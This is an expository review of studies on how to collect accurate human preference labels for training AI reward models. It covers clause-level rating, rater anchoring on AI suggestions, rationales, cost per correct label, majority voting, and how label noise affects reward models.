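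The marks did help with training. A small Llama model rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. Four people then compared the trained models' answers. The model trained on rewrites had an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 1634, compared with 1465 for a model trained on ordinary choices. This gap implies people would prefer the first model's answers about 73% of the time, with a 95% interval from 51% to 81%. The improvement shows that marked passages are useful instructions for rewriting, but not that the annotators caught more errors, and the people who judged the final answers may have missed errors too.

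### Checking every clause, or half of them

Raters can't skip a claim if the interface requires a judgment on each one. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. The summaries averaged more than 200 words and came from people and from models that are now long out of date. Freelancers with relevant professional experience either scored a whole summary for faithfulness to its source or judged each clause as supported or unsupported. The second method scored a summary by the share of its clauses judged supported.

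Three people rated each summary with each method. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between their scores (the standard deviation) was 14.0 when they rated whole summaries and 7.8 when they rated clause by clause. For the stories alone, the spread fell from 18.5 to 6.8.

Some of this improvement comes from how the scores are calculated. When raters score a whole summary by feel, one may give 60 where another would give 80 for the same quality. Scoring by the share of clauses accepted leaves less room for personal scales. Raters can also reach the same score by finding different errors, since two people who each reject two of 25 clauses both give a 92, whichever clauses they rejected. The comparison doesn't show that splitting the task made raters more accurate, because it used no gold labels and the clause-by-clause raters also had highlighted source passages to guide them.

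Krishna and colleagues measured accuracy when they tested the highlighting. They changed 50 clauses in human-written story summaries, for example by swapping a name or adding a negation, and mixed them with 50 unchanged ones.

| Passages highlighted in the source | Accuracy | Median time per clause | Median time for each of the first five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41 seconds | 116 seconds |
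| Chosen by software | 92% | 48 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Chosen by the researchers | 92% | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |

Highlighting didn't improve accuracy, even when the researchers chose the passages by hand, though 93% leaves little room for improvement. It saved time only at the start, probably because raters soon knew the story well enough to find things themselves. A rater who moves to a new subject with every item never gains that familiarity, so the last column may be a better guide to preference labelling. Relying on highlights to save time is also risky, because several raters said that the highlights left out necessary context or pointed to the wrong place. The researchers advise raters to read the whole source rather than rely on highlights alone.

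The 93% accuracy for clause-by-clause checking is encouraging, but the participants were experienced, the errors were fairly obvious, and the researchers paid participants for the time they took. At 41 seconds per clause, 20 clauses take almost 14 minutes.

To see whether raters could do less work, Krishna and colleagues calculated what would have happened if each person had rated a random half of the clauses. The summaries ranked in much the same order as with the full ratings (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means an identical order), though some of this agreement is automatic because the half ratings are part of the full ratings. The spread between raters rose by 30–40%.

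Rating half the clauses works better for comparing systems than for labelling individual responses. Suppose a response contains one false claim and three raters each check a different random half. There is an 87.5% chance that at least one rater sees the claim, but only a 50% chance that two or more do. If the developer takes a majority vote, the label will often miss the error. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that partial rating may miss problems in summaries with very few errors. They were less concerned about this in 2023 because the systems they studied made many errors.

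### Deciding before seeing the AI's advice

The order of work matters most when the screen includes an AI's opinion, because a rater who decides before seeing that opinion can't anchor on it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 US workers on Mechanical Turk. Workers looked at photos of meals rather than language-model outputs, and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a suitable replacement, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested answers with explanations and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion at once, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they decided first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

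| What workers saw | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 8% | 56% |
| One of the three designs meant to prompt thought | 27% | 57% |

The three designs reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not remove it, and overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, workers who saw its suggestion at once were right about 72% of the time, compared with about 67% for workers who used the three designs. So the extra thought led some people to reject good advice. If those rates held for other AIs, the designs would improve overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

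The researchers found no significant differences between the three designs, so the results don't single out deciding first as the best option. As in the maze studies, the simulated AI's mistakes were also visible, because it had overlooked an ingredient that the worker could see, whereas a false date in a text may be harder to spot.

Deciding first takes longer, because the rater makes a full judgement before getting any help. The 30-second wait would take a sixth of a three-minute deadline. Workers rated the three designs as more complex than the immediate suggestion (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but the differences in trust and willingness to use the system were small and could have been due to chance. Across all workers, those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so satisfaction is a poor guide to performance here too.

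The benefit may also depend on the person. Among workers who said they enjoy mental effort, the three designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% when the AI was wrong. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the right ingredient, so the evidence for a difference between them is mixed.

If raters label each item before seeing the AI's answer, the screen can record both their first and final labels. The developer can then see how often the AI changed a rater's mind and, where gold labels exist, whether the change was for the better. The meal study doesn't address this advantage, and no such record exists for the NIST judges who saw GPT-4o's label from the start. However, raters who know that help is coming may make the first judgement carelessly, which would make the AI look more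 useful than it is.

### Giving a reason with the label

Asking raters to justify a label may also make them more careful. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) tested this with crowdworkers who judged whether web pages were relevant to a search topic. One version of the task asked only for a label, while another also required workers to copy two or three sentences from the page that supported their label. The researchers checked the labels against those of trained assessors at TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. Across more than 10,000 judgements, workers who had to supply an excerpt were more accurate, even though the researchers ignored the excerpts when scoring the labels.

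Requiring an excerpt probably helps partly because it discourages cheating. A worker paid per task can click a label at random in a second, but finding a plausible excerpt for a random label takes about as much effort as doing the task honestly. The worker may also expect someone to check the excerpt. If discouraging cheating is the main reason, the requirement would help less with conscientious raters who lack time or knowledge.

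The extra time depended on experience. In *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) report that workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without. People who stay for 20 tasks may be quicker than those who leave, so the two-second difference may not apply to everyone. In an earlier study by Zaidan and colleagues (2007), annotators marked several phrases in film reviews, and giving reasons doubled the time. CH-Wang and colleagues cite this study as evidence that reasons add little work, which is hard to reconcile with Kutlu and colleagues' account.

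It also matters which answers require a reason. In the greenhouse gas study described earlier, workers had to enter a correct value only when they rejected the AI's figure, and they accepted more wrong figures as a result. The excerpt, by contrast, was required for every label, so neither answer was easier to give.

Reasons written in the rater's own words are harder to check automatically than copied text, and they have been studied less. *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021) asked crowdworkers to justify their ratings of statements about COVID-19. Workers tended to make fewer errors on statements where they wrote more in their own words, but the differences were small. Better workers may also write more, so this doesn't show that asking for written reasons improves accuracy.

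Excerpts can also help a second person check the label. McDonnell and colleagues had one worker give a label with an excerpt and a second worker confirm or correct it. This improved accuracy further with the same number of workers and at the same cost. But the first worker chooses what the second one looks at, so if the excerpt supports the label and another part of the page contradicts it, the second worker may never see the contradiction.

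Results improved further when the researchers discarded judgements whose excerpts had little in common with those of other workers. That makes sense for web pages where one passage answers the question. With long AI answers, the filter might discard the only rater who had found the error, since CH-Wang and colleagues found almost no agreement on which passages to mark.

Attaching reasons to gold labels could also help. In a pilot by McDonnell and colleagues, the crowd and one of the researchers agreed with each other but not with the official TREC labels. Those labels came without reasons, so the team could not explain the disagreement and used a different set for the main study.

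Copied excerpts work better for showing some errors than others. A rater can copy two sentences that contradict each other, but has nothing to copy when a step is missing. To show that a date is false, the rater needs time to find a line in a source outside the answer.

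## When is the added information worth its cost?

A team that collects labels on a fixed budget can show each rater more material, allow more time, recruit or train better raters, or have several raters judge the same item and take the majority answer. Each of these raises the cost per item, so the team will label fewer items.

### Cost per correct label

One way to compare the options is the cost per correct label:

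(w × t × k + m) / q

Here w is pay per minute, t is minutes per rating, k is the number of raters per item, m is the cost of preparing the item and any added material, and q is the chance that the final label is right.

Cost per correct label, used alone, favours fast, careless work. At Google's 2023 rate of 70 cents for three minutes, a rater who spends five seconds guessing between two options costs about 4 cents per correct label, even though the labels are worthless. A team should therefore also calculate the cost of each extra correct label, which is the added cost divided by the gain in accuracy.

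The table applies both measures to 1,000 items at Google's rate. The accuracies for single raters come from the 280 hard sentences in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. The figure for three raters assumes their mistakes are independent, and the extra 90 seconds for reading quotations is invented.

| Plan | Total pay | Correct labels | Pay per correct label | Pay per extra correct label |
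|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, 3 minutes | $700 | 673 | $1.04 | – |
| One rater with quotations, 4.5 minutes | $1,050 | 733 | $1.43 | $5.83 |
| Three raters, 3 minutes each | $2,100 | 749 | $2.80 | $18.42 |

Three raters are slightly more accurate than one rater with quotations, but each extra correct label costs about three times as much. Quotations would lose this cost advantage only if they lengthened the task to about 7.7 minutes. If unassisted accuracy was 69.3%, as in one of the paper's chart captions, three independent raters would get 77.5% right, compared with 73.3% for one rater with quotations. The three raters' lead would then be wider, but they would need three times the labour if each rating took the same time.

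The table leaves out m. Jain and colleagues ran their assistant 50 times on each sentence, with web searches. The team would have to pay for that computing and for gold labels to find out whether the quotations help.

Added material usually takes up raters' time too. Every form of assistance that Jain and colleagues tested slowed raters. Search results alone slowed them the most, without a significant gain in accuracy. The accuracy bonus also slowed raters, so a team that offered it would pay for the bonus and the extra time with no clear improvement in the labels. DxHF, the layout that splits responses into claims, added 18 seconds per choice and raised agreement with an earlier crowd by 4.7 points, or about 6.4 minutes of extra work for each additional match.

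Few developers publish what they pay per label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference dataset, reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair and 10 seconds to 5 minutes of work on each. Some of the annotators were unpaid co-authors, so a team that pays everyone would probably spend more.

### Why five raters are not five independent opinions

The standard calculation for majority votes appears in Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, an early study of when to collect several labels for one item. If each of 2N + 1 raters is right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

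q = Σ C(2N+1, i) × p^(2N+1−i) × (1−p)^i, summed from i = 0 to N

where i is the number of raters who are wrong and C(2N+1, i) is the number of ways to choose them. For three raters, this simplifies to 3p² − 2p³. Voting helps most when raters are moderately accurate. Three raters at 70% give a majority that is right 78% of the time, while raters at 90% have little left to gain.

Majority voting improves real raters' accuracy much less than the formula for independent raters predicts. In the first wave of Jain's study, unassisted raters were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote of five independent raters with that accuracy would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time, or 84.7% according to the paper's appendix. In the third wave, individuals were right 82.7% of the time and the majority vote of about 3.6 raters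 was right 85.8% of the time, while three independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have reached 92%.

Items differ in difficulty, which explains part of the shortfall. Suppose every rater knows the answer to the same half of the items and guesses on the other half. Each rater is 75% accurate. A majority vote of five raters, or of 500, is also 75% accurate, because on the items nobody knows, the majority is still right only half the time.

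Raters also share mistakes. If the top search result for a question is wrong, most raters who search will find the same wrong answer. Each rater may then be right less than half the time on that question, which makes a larger panel more likely to be wrong than a single rater.

Because of the shortfall, voting looks slow compared with using better or more careful raters. In Jain's first wave, the extra votes took about 10.7 minutes per sentence and raised accuracy by 5.5 to 9.6 points, or roughly two to three hours of work per extra correct label. By the third wave, unassisted individuals were 7.6 points more accurate. Raters in that wave averaged 4.6 minutes per sentence, up from 2.4 in the first, though most had assistance, which slows people down. If unassisted raters also took 4.6 minutes, each extra correct label took about 29 minutes of additional work.

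That comparison overstates the benefit of extra time, because the third-wave raters were also more practised. New raters might not do as well if a team simply doubled their time. But Sheng and colleagues also show that one good rater can be more accurate than a majority vote. If three independent raters are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time. A team that can identify the best rater could pay them more than twice as much as each of the others and still spend less than it would on all three.

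### Voting on misleading advice

An AI explanation can lead raters to make the same mistakes, because they all read the same one. The next table applies the voting formula to Jain's results on the hard sentences. The table treats raters as independent within each column, which makes voting look better than it would be in practice.

| What raters saw | AI right: one rater → five | AI wrong: one rater → five | All 280 sentences: one rater → five |
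|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71% → 85% | 62% → 71% | 67% → 80% |
| Quotations | 79% → 94% | 64% → 75% | 73% → 86% |
| Quotations, explanation and verdicts | 86% → 98% | 43% → 37% | 70% → 74% |

The fullest display beats no assistance by three points when one rater judges each sentence, but trails it by about six when five raters vote. When the AI is wrong, most raters who see its explanation and verdicts are wrong too, so each added vote makes a wrong majority more likely. A team that tests displays on single ratings but then uses panels could therefore choose the wrong display.

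In the follow-up round of Jain's study, the majority vote on the hard sentences was right 84.5% of the time among raters who saw quotations, compared with 71.3% among less practised raters who didn't. In the third wave, where both groups had similar practice, the published overall accuracies imply that the majority vote was right about 80% of the time with quotations and 78% without.

### Random and systematic errors in training

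Errors can harm a reward model differently even when label accuracy is the same. Suppose 80% of raters prefer response A to response B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap is 1.39 in favour of A. If a software fault reverses a fifth of the labels at random, the recorded share falls to 68% and the gap to 0.75. The reward model still ranks A first, and more labels would make that ranking more reliable.

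When raters make systematic errors, such as choosing the more confident response when it is false, more labels from similar raters only reinforce those errors.

Added information can reduce raters' errors where the AI is right while increasing them where it is wrong. Of the mistakes Jain's unassisted raters made on hard sentences, just under half were on sentences the AI fact-checker had misjudged. Raters who saw the AI's explanation and verdicts made slightly fewer mistakes in total, but nearly three-quarters were on sentences it had misjudged. A model trained on these labels might learn to make the same mistakes as the fact-checker.

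Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied how firmly people hold their preferences and what happens when labels are wrong. In the human experiment, 50 people recruited on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset. After half of the choices, a page showed the selected response and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, labeled as the participant's choice. Psychologists call a failure to notice such a swap choice blindness.

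Participants explicitly objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other response, which called Lucifer a planet.

The 91% probably overstates how many swaps people failed to notice. The classification of the written reasons is more informative:

| What the participant wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
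|---|---|
| An explicit objection | 9.0% |
| A reason that matched the response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| A reason that matched the swapped response | 21.0% |
| A vague reason that could fit either | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the reasons clearly defended the wrong response. People whose reasons fit their original choice may have remembered it without looking closely at the page. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. AI models did most of the classifying, with some manual checks.

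The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because the participants had already made their choices when the swaps took place, and an ordinary rating screen doesn't swap anything. The participants may also have cared little about many of the pairs. Their choices matched the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, and someone who finds two responses equally poor has little reason to remember which one they picked. The result weakens the case for asking raters to explain a label afterwards, because people can write a plausible reason for a choice they didn't make.

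### What wrong labels did to reward models

Wu then trained two reward models on 160,800 pairs from the same dataset after reversing some of the labels. The reversals were simulated, not taken from the 50 participants. One model had 86 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and the other had 2 billion.

Randomly reversing labels shrank the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. The gap halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy on new pairs fell much less, by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%. Wu treats this as a hidden danger, since a developer who monitors accuracy would hardly notice the damage. But random errors are expected to shrink the gap, as in the example above, and the small loss of accuracy suggests the model still ranked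 most pairs the same way.

A better reason for concern is that models trained on noisier labels relied more on response length. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Random mistakes by raters can therefore produce a systematic preference for long answers.

Errors with a pattern did more damage than random ones. When Wu reversed a random 30% of the labels, the smaller model disagreed with a model trained on the original labels on 20% of new pairs. Disagreement was 23% when the reversed labels were those of the clear cases, the pairs with the largest score gaps, and 40% when they were those of the close calls, the pairs with the smallest gaps.

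Wu argues that people are most likely to lose track of their preferences on close calls. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from AI judges, not the human participants. Wu's test also reversed all of the close calls, which is harsher than ordinary uncertainty, because raters who can't decide would get about half of them wrong.

To see how wrong labels affect outputs, Wu used another model to generate 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then selected the response that each reward model scored highest. Wu graded the selected responses with the reward model trained on the original labels. The benefit of selection shrank as more labels were wrong, and at 50% the selected responses were no better than random ones. But the reward model trained with 50% wrong labels still gave its selected responses higher scores when there were more to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores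 would have seen apparent progress.

The 50% result was unavoidable because labels reversed half the time carry no information. The grading also favoured the original reward model, which scored its own selections, and no people judged the selected responses. The experiment shows that noisy labels change which responses a reward model selects, but it provides little evidence of how much worse a reader would find those responses.

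### Removing inconsistent raters

A team could also try to improve its labels by dropping unreliable raters. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 annotators rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, on a scale of 0 to 100. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgement on harm for 18.6% of the prompts.

The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of the same annotator's ratings. They treated a high ratio as a sign of inconsistency. Annotators in the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than those in the less consistent half.

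The result shows that a majority label can depend on who is on the panel, but not that the new labels are better. The dataset has no gold labels for harm, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. The size of the effect is also unclear. In simulations with panels of five, 17 prompts changed label when only consistent annotators voted, and 11 did when only inconsistent ones voted. These counts don't clearly match the 18.6%.

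The measure itself is a more serious problem. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who rates a question about preventing self-harm at 5 and a request for methods at 95 is making a sensible distinction, but it raises the ratio and makes them look less consistent than someone who rates everything about self-harm near 90. Filtering may therefore have removed annotators who make finer or more lenient judgements, which would raise the average harm rating even if those judgements were sound.

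Repeated items give a clearer sign of random error. In another dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They suggest adding a few repeats, which adds little work and shows how much each rater's answers vary. Repeats can't reveal a systematic error, though, because a rater who always trusts confident text will give the same wrong answer twice.

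### More labels per item or more items

If errors are mostly random, a team still has to decide whether to relabel an old item or label a new one. Sheng and colleagues tested this on 12 datasets by adding random errors to known labels and training simple classifiers. In one dataset, relabelling old items worked better when labels were 60% accurate and the team started with 100 items, while labelling new items worked better with 80% accuracy and 50 starting items.

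The cost of an unlabelled item also matters. When an unlabelled item cost three times as much as a label, an item with five labels cost only twice as much as an item with one (8 units against 4). At these costs and 60% accuracy, collecting five labels beat or matched single labels on all 12 datasets.

Repeat labels are usually less worthwhile in preference labelling. A model can write two responses cheaply, but every additional rater has to read them from the beginning, so labelling accounts for most of the cost. Reading agent logs can take each rater more than half an hour. The experiments also assumed that errors were independent and items were equally difficult. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic, and Jain's results contradict them.

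*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) provides evidence from real labels in three datasets about emotions in conversation. The first extra label on an item improved predictions of the full panel's answers more than the second did. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed budget across items worked better than concentrating it on fewer items, and the difference was significant in 14. These results are about predicting a panel's answers, so they don't show which method finds more factual errors.

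More items help only if their labels are good enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million pairs without quality control brought almost no improvement, while adding checked pairs steadily improved the reward model.

### Spending more on uncertain items

A team doesn't have to treat every item alike. When Sheng and colleagues relabelled items on which both the existing labels and the trained model were uncertain, average accuracy across the 12 datasets was 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when they spread the extra labels evenly.

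Jain and colleagues saved more by letting the AI label the sentences it was confident about. Only 15% of the sentences went to people, so even with 5.5 ratings each, the team needed about 1,540 ratings. One unassisted rating per sentence would have taken 1,918 ratings and produced much less accurate labels. If hard sentences take longer to rate, the approach would save proportionally less in pay than in ratings. It also depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy.

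A developer could also use AI to produce all the preference labels. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compared human and AI-generated preference data at fixed budgets. Models trained on AI-generated data reached high win rates cheaply but soon stopped improving. Matching them on helpfulness with human data took more than ten times the budget, and models trained on human data never caught up on summarisation within the budgets tested. The study covered relatively small models and one training method, and an AI judge may favour models trained on AI preferences.

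AI labels can also contain systematic errors that no rater gets a chance to correct. The published accuracies imply that Jain's AI fact-checker was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it handled alone. A team that sent a random 200 of those sentences to trained human fact-checkers could expect to find about 15 of the errors and look for a pattern in them before training on the remaining sentences.
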